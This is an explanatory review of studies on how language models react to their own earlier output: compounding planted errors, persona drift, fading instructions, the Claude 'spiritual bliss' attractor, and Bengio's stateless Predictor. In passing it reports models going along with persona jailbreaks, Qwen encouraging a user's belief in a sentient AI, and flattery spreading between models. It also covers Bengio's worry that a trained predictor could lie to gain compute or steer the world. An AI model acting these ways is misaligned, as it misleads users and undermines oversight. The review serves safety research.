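Li, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* by replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated enough times to match the original word count. On 264 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the long one by 0.068. Scores therefore depended on the content of the replies and hardly at all on their length.

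The effect varied widely by task and model. Over all 2,973 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by an average of only 0.027. It raised them by 0.223 on tool calls but lowered them by 0.133 on code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth building on. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse on average without its replies. On tasks marked only right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

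Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, and the replies that mattered were not especially close to the end. The 63.7% figure probably overstates the effect of single replies, because the researchers chose conversations that had failed and gave each several new chances to succeed, and results varied somewhat from run to run. When they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

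In real conversations, models often don't need the full text of past replies to answer well. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took conversations between people and chatbots from two public collections and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer each message with different amounts of history. A GPT-5 judge compared the answers. Replacing every past reply with a one-sentence summary often gave equal or better answers with about an eighth of the text. Replacing the replies with a bare placeholder lowered quality modestly, while also deleting the user's earlier messages lowered it severely. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense without any history.

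They also looked for *context pollution*, in which an error, invention or habit from an earlier reply turns up in a later one. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP, then asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from UMAP, which caused a bug. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it found pollution in 104 of them, or about 14%. When they replaced the past replies with Wikipedia passages or random code of the same length, the pollution disappeared in all 96 cases they retested.

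That result rules out the possibility that the same flaws would have appeared after any long text. It is otherwise less informative than it looks, because pollution means carrying something over from an earlier reply, and an unrelated encyclopedia passage contains nothing relevant to carry over. In one case, GPT-5.2's output included an apology for the Wikipedia passages, describing them as garbage text in its earlier replies.

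Training can reduce the damage without deleting anything from the conversation when the model is in use. Zheng and colleagues had a model write its replies with the full history in its context. A slowly updated copy of the model then computed token probabilities for each reply without the earlier replies in its context, and training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. For the last answer, the copy was also given the full task in one place. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the multi-turn conversations from 52.8% to 66.1%, and changed its accuracy on single-message tasks by less than one point. Without the training on intermediate replies, accuracy was 4.5 points lower, so part of the gain came from how the model wrote text it would later read.

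### Whether the mistakes have to be the model's own

The planted totals in the running-sum experiment came from a program, and the failed attempts in *Contextual Drag* came mostly from other models. Both led to new mistakes, so the earlier mistakes don't need to be the model's own.

The past mistake doesn't have to be one the model would be likely to make. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as if the model had already given them. When the same wrong answer appeared ten times, seven open models repeated it in 75 to 99% of their incorrect answers to a set of difficult science questions. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would have given 33%. More repetition made the models less accurate. In three of the models, one planted mistake lowered accuracy by 10 to 42%, and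 five repetitions lowered it by 24 to 62%.

Whether a mistake has more effect when it appears to come from the user or from the model varies between tasks. On coding problems, a wrong solution suggested by the user cut the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 45% on average, while five turns of wrong solutions in the assistant's voice cut it by 36%. On controversial claims, the assistant's voice had more influence. The models reversed their usual position 28% of the time when an earlier reply in their own voice took the opposite side, and 18% when the user did. Without either, they departed from it less than 5% of the time.

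Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested the role of the speaker most directly. In one condition the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply already begins by saying that the answer is 3. The model then continues. The *self-correction blind spot* compares how often it reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

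blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes but only 20% of the same mistakes in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models were often able to correct a mistake but didn't when it was in their own reply.

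Someone else planted the mistakes in both conditions, so this gap has less to do with authorship than it seems. The mistake's position also differs: after a user's message, the model starts a new turn, where it's natural to respond to someone else, while in the middle of its own reply it has to interrupt itself. Tsui therefore claims only that the conversational role matters. Shifting two models' internal activity toward what it looks like when the mistake comes from the user made them correct themselves more often.

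The blind spot is also much smaller for mistakes that models make themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. So when a model repeats a mistake in an ordinary transcript, the cause may be missing knowledge rather than the first mistake. Experiments with planted mistakes avoid this problem, but they provide little evidence about how often a model's natural mistakes lead to new ones.

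The blind spot seems to come partly from the training data. In five common collections of ordinary post-training examples, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two large collections of reasoning examples, the typical example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Adding "Wait" after the planted mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training, and training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced it by 76%.

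Nam and colleagues reduced the harm in a similar way, by planting mistakes during reinforcement learning and rewarding correct answers. When mistakes were planted in the assistant's voice, their models were 43% more accurate than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the training did not reliably help the models fix their own wrong answers over several attempts. A model that ignores a bad answer can only do as well as it would have done without it, and some problems are too hard for it even then.

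### Careless speakers and copied patterns

One explanation is that the model treats mistakes as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a careful speaker makes a mistake in 1% of answers and a careless one in 50%, and the model starts with a 10% probability that the speaker is careless. The chance of a mistake is then 5.9%. After one mistake, the probability that the speaker is careless rises to about 85%, and the chance of another mistake rises to about 42.5%. Sinha and colleagues favour a similar explanation. They compare self-conditioning to persona drift and describe the model as drifting towards a personality that makes errors.

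As with Ben's sour replies, an ideal predictor would react to mistakes in this way without making more of them on average. The edited histories show that models react to mistakes, but they can't show whether a model would get steadily worse on its own, because the experimenters chose how many mistakes to plant. Turn accuracy did fall on average in the unedited runs, but those runs also got longer, and length alone lowered accuracy in the same models.

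The running-sum experiment is the best evidence that a model infers a careless speaker from its past mistakes. Each turn has a new total, so the model can't produce a wrong answer just by copying an earlier one. But it may have learned only that the totals in this text are wrong, without inferring anything about the speaker that would apply elsewhere.

Much of the other evidence looks like plain copying. Nam and colleagues found that models repeated the exact planted answer, and Cheng and colleagues found solutions with the same structure as the failed attempt. Models also copy replies that contain no mistake, which can't be explained by the model playing a careless speaker. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a question from a collection of real users' messages 50 times, it normally gave about 49 different replies. After five copies of one of its own replies, it gave about 8.

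The two explanations make different predictions about other tasks. If a model infers that the speaker is careless, wrong sums should also lead to more spelling mistakes, invented facts and forgotten instructions. If it copies a pattern, the new mistakes should be similar in kind to the earlier ones. None of these experiments planted mistakes in one skill and then tested an unrelated one. Fine-tuning on flawed code changed a model's behavior far beyond code, but that training altered the network's weights, and a few wrong answers in the context might not have such a broad effect.

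## Experiments on characters that fade, shift or settle in long conversations

Researchers use the term *persona drift* for a chatbot's gradual movement away from its assigned or usual character. Drift is harder to score than an arithmetic mistake, and harder to trace to a cause. By the time it shows, the context holds many more of the model's own replies and the user's messages, and the opening instruction makes up a smaller share of the text. Of these possible causes, only the model's own replies belong to the feedback loop. Most studies of drift let a conversation run and record where it goes, so they separate the causes less cleanly than the experiments with edited histories did for mistakes.

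### Drifting away from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked a chatbot's character as a single number. They told three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. Each model answered the same 240 questions in each role, under five versions of the role's instruction. Another model discarded the answers that weren't in role, and the researchers averaged the network's internal activity over the rest. They also averaged its activity over the model's ordinary answers, then subtracted the average of the roles from this ordinary average. The resulting direction is the *Assistant Axis*. A reply's position along it measures how closely the network's activity resembles its activity as the ordinary Assistant.

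A subtraction like this always produces some direction, so Lu and colleagues checked the axis against the direction along which the roles differ most from one another, computed without the ordinary answers. This second direction was similar to the axis in all three models, and the ordinary Assistant lay close to one end of it, near roles such as reviewer and consultant. Pushing the network's activity along the axis, away from the Assistant, made the models more likely to claim another identity, and in Qwen's case a birthplace and a career. Pushing further made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

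The researchers then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. All three models did this with each of the three models that played the user.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a reply's position on the axis depends more on the user's latest message than on the model's earlier position. They converted each user message into numbers that represent its meaning, and used these to predict where the next reply would fall. The messages accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. If each message had moved the character a little further from its previous position,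 the messages should have predicted that movement well.

This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the regressions used only the messages as predictors and left out the earlier position. A conversation about grief has sad messages and un-Assistant-like replies throughout, so a message may partly identify the kind of conversation. The model's own words could also matter by changing what the user says next. In one of the messages that caused drift, the user complains that the model is "still hedging", which makes sense only after a hedged reply. A cleaner test would keep the latest message and swap the earlier replies.

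One conversation is strong evidence that a character's own lines don't always keep a model in character. The user began by telling Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from the Assistant, while requests for ordinary explanations moved it back, eventually to its normal range. When the user then asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. The original instruction and all the broker's lines were still in the context.

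To test whether movement along the axis causes bad behaviour, Lu and colleagues put a floor under it, a method they call *activation capping*:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activity at one token, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis, and τ is the floor. If the position is 2 and the floor is 5, the formula adds three units toward the Assistant. If the position is above the floor, nothing changes. The researchers set the floor near the Assistant's average position and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign a persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

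Capping also changed whole conversations. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that they were discovering a sentient AI, telling them they were "touching the edges of something real". When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap on, Qwen hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. So the user's messages were not enough to produce the harmful replies when the cap kept the network's activity near the Assistant's. But the cap acts directly on every reply, so the replay doesn't show how much Qwen's earlier replies had contributed to the harmful ones that followed.

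A character far from the Assistant is not necessarily malicious. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers to the next question. Replies near the Assistant's end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

### Assigned characters that fade

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots told to play a character became less like it over a long conversation, the opposite of what we would expect if a character's own lines strengthened it. The researchers gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, eight fictional characters to play, such as Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. In half of them, an interviewer asked about the character's life and opinions, and in the other half, the user wanted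 ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at evenly spaced points and asked separate test questions at each one.

The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and more so when the user wanted ordinary help. Replies showed less of the character's knowledge and style, and models broke character more often. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers the same model gave with no assigned character. They also gave harmful answers less often. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first went along with a question about the most painful way to kill someone, but refused after 102 rounds of interview.

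Luz de Araujo and colleagues also searched for combinations of words that distinguish a character's answers from the model's plain ones, such as "Magnificent" for Gaston and "As an AI" for the plain answers. After a full conversation, they found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start. The characters' patterns became rarer while the plain model's became more common, so the models were returning to their defaults rather than becoming incoherent.

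The conversations all fitted within the models' context windows, so the instruction and all of the character's lines were still available. The user's messages came from fixed lists, so no user could react to the model and draw it out of character. Gaston faded even with the instruction and a hundred of his own replies in context. The result therefore counts strongly against the simple idea that any character grows stronger as it keeps talking.

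The result doesn't rule out feedback that favours the default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gaston would give a plain, unboastful recipe 20% of the time and the Assistant 90%. Each plain recipe then multiplies the Assistant's odds by 4.5. If Gaston starts with a weight of 99%, four plain recipes in a row reduce it to 19%. An ideal predictor that gave Gaston a 99% weight would seldom write four in a row. But a network with a strong trained habit of giving plain recipes might, and its own lapses would then count as evidence that the Assistant was speaking. This would also explain why requests for help made the characters fade faster.

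The sampling method may also have contributed. The models ran at a temperature of zero, where the default style could prevail because its words were slightly more likely. Repeating the conversations at a temperature of 1 would test this. Replacing the later, faded replies with new ones in Gaston's voice would show whether the model's own lapses had kept it from returning to that voice. The characters lasted longer in the interviews, but there the earlier replies were more in character and the questions were also about the character, so the comparison can't separate these two possible causes.

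Larger models kept their characters better, but even the largest lost some of them. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a growing conversation weakens the influence of the character's description, which must compete with habits the model learned in training.

### Whether the first instruction loses its hold

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as to answer only in French or to sound joyful. In each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the partner's latest message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program, for example one that estimated whether the text was French. Across 200 conversations, the copies followed their own instructions markedly less by the eighth round and gradually began to follow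 their partner's, which they had never been given. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions more consistently, but its score still fell by 10%.

The proposed cause is *attention decay*. A transformer processes its context through many attention heads, each of which divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 100-token instruction would receive 10% of it in a text of 1,000 tokens and 5% in a text of 2,000, regardless of who wrote the other tokens. But in one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the instruction's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply when the partner's next message came in. So the partner's words appear to have drawn attention away from the instruction, while the model's own words had little effect. Li and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model of the network to show why this might happen. Tokens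 that the network generates stay in the same narrow region of its internal space as the instruction, but a user's tokens can fall anywhere and widen that region.

Attention to the instruction and obedience to it fell in the same kind of conversation, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. The researchers therefore raised the instruction's share of attention directly, from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The models then followed their instructions for longer but scored somewhat lower on a general-knowledge test. This shows that attention can be used to control drift, but not that lost attention causes it, because stronger attention to an instruction would probably improve obedience whatever had weakened it.

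Recent models still drift, and repeating the instruction only partly helps. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns. After every four turns, a panel of models rated 18 symptoms in those turns, for a total between 0 and 54. In some conversations, the researchers sent the model playing the student a private message before some of its replies. Each row of the table gives averages over 200 conversations.

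| Private message to the student | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona description, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Advice on the behaviours that had changed, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending the reminder or the description only after a measured drift, instead of on a schedule, made no clear difference overall. The most effective advice came from a separate model that compared the student's recent symptoms with those at the start and wrote new instructions about the ones that had become too weak or too strong.

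If a fading instruction were the whole cause, restating the full description next to the latest message should restore the character. Restating it roughly stopped the decline for a while. The score rose by 0.8 points on average over stretches with a restated description and fell by 5.2 over the others. But the score didn't return to its starting level, so the student's own recent, milder replies may also have had an effect. The test isn't decisive, because each rated stretch contained two of the student's replies and the private message restating the description applied only to the first. Some of the decline may also reflect a change of subject rather than of character, since a student who has moved on to another subject may show fewer symptoms in the latest four turns.

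### The model's surprise at in-character text

Scores for whole replies don't show how quickly a model changes its forecast of who is speaking. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* has the most detailed measurements of this. Playing a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant in turn, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about looking at the stars. The test then fed each answer back to the model, once under the original role prompt and once under a prompt that described a helpful assistant, and measured the model's surprise at each token, meaning how little probability it had given that token.

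Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high under the assistant prompt, but the gap was much smaller by token 80. The paper suggests, only as speculation, that weight was shifting from the Assistant to the role.

The shift may be faster than it appears on the curves, which show a running average from the first token onwards. Suppose the assistant prompt added three units of surprise to each of the first ten tokens and none to any later token. The running average of the extra surprise would be 3 at token 10, 1.5 at token 20 and still about 0.4 at token 80, even though the model had fully adjusted after ten tokens. The first point on the curves is also suspect, because it implies that the model gave the opening token a probability below one in three million, even under the prompt that had produced it. This looks more like an error in how the text was scored than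 the model's real prediction.

G. and Lindsey also had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue passages of web text and tracked its uncertainty about the next token. At a temperature of 1, its uncertainty stayed roughly level as the text grew. It rose at a high temperature and fell only at lower temperatures, which make likely tokens even more likely to be chosen.

In the post-trained model, the default character has an advantage. G. and Lindsey had the model write in eight personas and then read each text under each persona's prompt. It was least uncertain about the next word when the reading persona matched the writing one, and its uncertainty was lowest of all when the default Assistant read its own text. The base model showed a much weaker pattern. The experiment measured certainty about the next word, which isn't the same as being drawn towards a character. But the results suggest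 that if a model slips into its default voice, the lapse will make its next prediction more confident than a line in any other voice would. This could help explain why Gaston fades and the Assistant doesn't.

### Copies of a model talking to each other

When two copies of a model talk to each other, no outside text enters after the opening prompt, so whatever develops must come from the prompt and the model's own output. But each copy receives the other's replies as messages from a user, so the model's habits of responding to users also affect the conversation.

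The best-known result of such a loop appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's 2025 report on the model's behaviour and safety. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other, with open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own nature. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji, or empty space presented as silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

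When the researchers let the copies end the conversation at any time, the copies ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude but had usually not reached the spiritual stage.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that small biases compound. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarizes his idea as each copy returning a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the message it answers, effusiveness would about double after seven replies and grow seventeenfold after 30. If a human partner instead replied with half the enthusiasm of each message, effusiveness would fall by almost half with every exchange and die out. This fits the early endings and the fact that ordinary users rarely see such transcripts, but any process that builds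 up gradually would fit them too. Scoring effusiveness reply by reply would show whether it grows by a steady proportion.

The martingale proof doesn't rule out this kind of growth, because it assumes that every line comes from the model's own forecast of what that speaker would write. Here the user's lines come from a network trained to write as the Assistant, and few human users write like the Assistant. For the purposes of the proof, each copy therefore keeps receiving outside evidence, even though the same network wrote it.

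Claude can also reach the blissful state without a friendly copy of itself to talk to. In automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it did so within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one test, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour. Claude planned a network of darknet contacts in its early messages, but by the end it was writing only Buddhist phrases. This is almost the opposite of what you would expect from the 2023 conjecture that bad characters are attractors. Anthropic reported no other comparable state.

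It is less clear whether the blissful character is an exaggerated Assistant or a departure from it. The copies were warm, curious and enthusiastic from the beginning, so the end state could be those traits at full strength. But in experiments by Lu and colleagues, conversations about AI consciousness were among those that moved models away from the Assistant, and models pushed far in that direction wrote mystical prose. Base models pushed towards the Assistant became less likely to describe themselves as having a spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues did not measure Claude, so their results don't settle the question.

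### Different models in the same conversation

Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in more ordinary conversations, using debates on 20 controversial topics. They gave two models the same arguments for and against a proposition, and assigned one to support it and the other to oppose it. After a neutral opening statement, the models debated for 20 turns. The two sides were either copies of one model (*self-play*) or different models (*mixed play*). The researchers converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic so that the subject of the debate wouldn't dominate the comparison.

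In self-play, the models' replies started in a shared region and moved apart, each model's replies toward a different region. To measure how separate the final replies were, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between one model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the average squared distance between the first model's final replies and their own centre. They interpret values above one as separation. Scores for eight models ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

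That threshold is too low, because the score can't be less than 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models whose final replies scattered equally around the same centre would therefore score 2. Four of the eight models scored below that, so the score alone doesn't show that the regions are distinct.

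Other parts of the experiment are better evidence. The models' replies moved apart over time, so the differences aren't only in how each model begins. When the researchers repeated some of the debates three times with different random draws, each model ended in a similar place. In a control where both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", the models again moved into different regions, so the assigned sides can't have caused that. Every model had the same topics and opening statements and talked only to a copy of itself, so the differences must come from the models' own tendencies and how they respond to their own output.

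In mixed play, the models' replies tended to partly converge. The final replies of two partners were on average 23.6% closer together than the same models' final replies in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash didn't get closer at all. Random variation between runs would leave this average near zero, so the partners probably influenced each other.

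It is harder to establish which model influences the other. Ko and Geiping drew a line from a model's final reply in self-play to its partner's final reply in self-play, and measured how far along it the model's final reply in mixed play fell. A value of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Each of Haiku's partners also moved further towards Haiku than Haiku moved towards them, although the difference was tiny with Qwen 3.5.

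This measure is high even without any influence. If all three final replies were random draws from the same region, the score would average 0.5, because the mixed-play reply would on average fall halfway between the other two. A model whose replies vary little would also appear harder to move than one whose replies vary a lot. The result for GPT-4.1 nano is based on only one partner, GPT-4o mini. Haiku's resistance is more convincing because it appeared with several partners and a separate measurement of style supports it.

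For that measurement, another model scored each reply for traits such as agreement, flattery and *meta-commentary* (remarks about the conversation itself). Haiku had the most meta-commentary in self-play, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.12. Partners made more such remarks when they talked to Haiku than to copies of themselves. Similarly, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite made their partners more flattering. So one model's words can strengthen a trait in another. This is hard to explain by a fading instruction, since the instructions were the same in both settings.

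Models drifted in all of these experiments, but mostly toward their usual behavior. Gaston gave way to the plain Assistant, and two copies of Haiku settled into the commentary that Haiku is prone to anyway. These habits probably come from training, since training is what made the models different from one another. However, Ko and Geiping did not run the base versions of their models, so they can't say which stage of training was responsible. The main exceptions were the therapy-like and philosophical conversations in which models moved away from the Assistant, and the user's messages pushed them in that direction.

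Opinions also settled instead of growing steadily more extreme. After each turn, Ko and Geiping had the models rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. In the neutral discussions, Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side and Haiku stayed below the midpoint, but neither kept moving further in the direction it leaned. Earlier work by He and colleagues found that single models reasoning step by step usually did keep moving, so compounding may depend on the task. In the mixed debates, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted towards neutral positions whichever side they had been given, while Grok's support stayed strong.

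## What changes when a system answers each question once with a probability

In all of these conversations, the model kept reading a transcript it had helped to write. The Scientist AI design has no such transcript. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who leads the Montréal nonprofit LawZero, proposed the design with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues worked out the mathematics of its main component, the *Predictor*, which takes in a question, returns a probability and keeps no record of either. A character therefore has no earlier lines to build on, but the training data or the wording of a question can still strengthen it.

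### One statement, one probability

The Predictor deals in statements that are either true or false, such as that it will rain in Montréal on 1 January 2030. A query is a pair (x, y), in which y is the statement in question and x is whatever the person asking wants to take as given. The ideal answer is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n observations and P₀ is a prior that gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions. The network returns an estimate of this number, written Q(y | x). In the simplest mode it does so in one pass. No code draws a token at random, and none adds the answer to x or to Dₙ.

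The dataset is built from the same text that ordinary language models learn from, but it records most sentences as claims that somebody made. One record might state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. This record is true even though the claim is false. Only measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs are entered as facts. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true as part of explaining why someone made it.

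Suppose there is a 50% chance that a restaurant sells cheeseburgers. A customer who has eaten there would mention cheeseburgers 90% of the time if it sells them and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so the customer's mention raises the probability to 90%. If the same sentence comes from a program that writes it about every restaurant, the probability stays at 50%. The fast-food chatbot that couldn't see the menu was like this program, but its model treated the sentence as if it came from the customer.

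### Why the answers don't become evidence

Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to be *stateless*, meaning its answer depends only on the current query. In the 2025 proposal, each query goes to a "fresh instance", and any memory the network uses while reading a long question starts empty. So two identical queries get the same answer, whatever anyone asked in between.

Remembering its own answers could make the system overconfident, even though the answers aren't random. Suppose the evidence moves a statement from even odds to 70%. If that answer went into the context and the system treated it as a second expert's opinion, based on separate evidence, it would multiply the odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3 again, which gives 84%. Another round would give 93%. Each round would push the probability further towards whichever side was already ahead, without any new evidence. Gemma 3 12B made a similar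 mistake when it became more confident about a city's latitude because it had seen its own answer. An ideal reasoner with the whole dataset would learn nothing from its own answer, because it calculated that answer from the dataset alone.

A released answer can still affect the world because people read it, so the Predictor has to treat the release as an intervention. Adding do(release q) to a query may change the probabilities of future events, but must not change those of past events. An answer can't have caused data that existed before it, so the order of time shows the direction of cause for past events, which recordings alone couldn't show in the game with the prize and the frog. For future events, the Predictor has to learn how people react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small cases in which a forecast affects its own outcome and adding the results to the training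 data.

Elections show why this is difficult. Suppose voters like to back a winner, so that a forecast of 20% for a candidate leads to a real chance of 20%, and a forecast of 80% leads to a real chance of 80%. Bengio and colleagues want the released number q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

and here both forecasts do. If voters prefer the underdog, there may be no such number. For example, a forecast above 50% might lead to a 30% chance of winning, and any lower forecast to a 60% chance. In either case, the paper leaves the choice of what to release to ordinary code around the Predictor, which must follow criteria that people can inspect. So there is still a feedback effect, but it runs through the voters. It can change who wins, but it doesn't change the Predictor's estimate of anything that happened before the release.

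### Training that ignores what the answers cause

A stateless network could still learn to steer people if training rewarded it for the effects of its answers. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the danger of training a question-answering system to be as accurate as possible in future. Such a system might do best by lying now so that people give it more computing power, or by making the world simpler and easier to predict.

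The 2026 paper therefore bars any training signal that depends on what the released answers cause, or on what someone expects them to cause. The rule covers the score that training tries to improve, how training changes the network, and which saved version is used. Engineers would break it if they released several versions and kept the one with the fewest errors in the following month. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. For example, training can penalise a wrong answer about whether a certain announcement would start a panic, because that is an ordinary question about the world.

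Bengio and colleagues also express the rule as a symmetry. If we relabel future events without changing the past or any of the prior probabilities, training should treat the relabelled Predictor exactly as it would the original.

Their example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. Releasing a higher forecast probability of "up" makes "up" more likely, though its actual probability stays between 25% and 75%. The prior is symmetric between up and down, so a Predictor with the same symmetry that favours "up" at −3 must favour "down" equally at 3. To steer the number to 5, the Predictor would have to favour "up" at both −3 and 3, which would break the symmetry.

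But it could still steer the number to 0, because nudging it down from 3 and up from −3 is symmetrical. The paper points this out and concedes that it would be hard to confirm from a system's answers that its training had the symmetry. Even if the training is symmetrical, a partly trained Predictor usually won't be, because its errors are lopsided.

### Luigi and Waluigi in both systems

In Vivek Hebbar's example, Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely to be the author. If someone asks an ideal Predictor about a text that the author hasn't started, it gives a 1/4 chance that the first token is B, a 1023/2048 chance that a B appears within the first ten tokens, and a 1/2 chance that one ever appears. None of these answers produces a token, so none is evidence about the author.

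| | Waluigi's weight in a generator that reads its own text | Waluigi's weight in the Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After ten As, or after ten queries | 1/1025 | 1/2 |
| After a B, or after a query about B | 1 | 1/2 |
| In the long run | 0 in half of all runs, 1 in the other half | 1/2 |

The two systems agree on average, because half of the generator's runs contain a B. But someone who reads a single run sees only one outcome, stated as if no other had been possible. From the Predictor's answer of one half, the reader learns that both outcomes are equally likely.

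The person asking can still change the weights through what they put in x. If x includes the statement that the text began with ten As, the Predictor gives Waluigi a weight of 1/1025, which is correct if somebody really wrote them. In the next query without that statement, Waluigi's weight is 1/2 again.

Answers don't change the weights. This is an advantage when the question is about a restaurant's menu but a drawback in fiction, because no number of questions about Ben would settle whether he was grudging.

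Joining separate answers doesn't produce a sensible text either. If code drew each token from a separate answer, nearly every text would have Bs scattered through it, as happens when a generator samples every token from the original prompt alone. To get a text with one consistent author, the code would have to add each drawn token to x before getting the probabilities for the next one, and it would then be running a generator. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would contain everything needed for this. A token's probability is the probability that the text continues with any of the completions beginning with that token, so the Predictor can give the same kind of next-token probabilities as an ordinary language model.

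### The weight that agents start with

If the Predictor gives a hypothesis about a scheming agent a weight of 1% after training, answering questions doesn't change that weight. A generator that samples ideally and gives the agent the same weight would write as that agent in about one run in a hundred. In the Predictor, the hypothesis has a small effect on every answer. Suppose someone asks whether an action will cause harm, and this hypothesis gives a probability of 100% while all the others give 2%. The Predictor's answer is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 3%.

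In this example, the villain hypothesis makes the Predictor more cautious. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that a posterior that includes a malicious agent also includes a forecast of the harm the agent would do, so it can model such agents without being one. They add that if such a hypothesis came to dominate, people could find it by asking the Predictor to explain its data.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that hypotheses with hidden goals would start with a very low prior probability. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves that probability, so the paper calculates that ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. A network with limited computing power would also predict its data less well if it used some of that power for planning toward a hidden goal.

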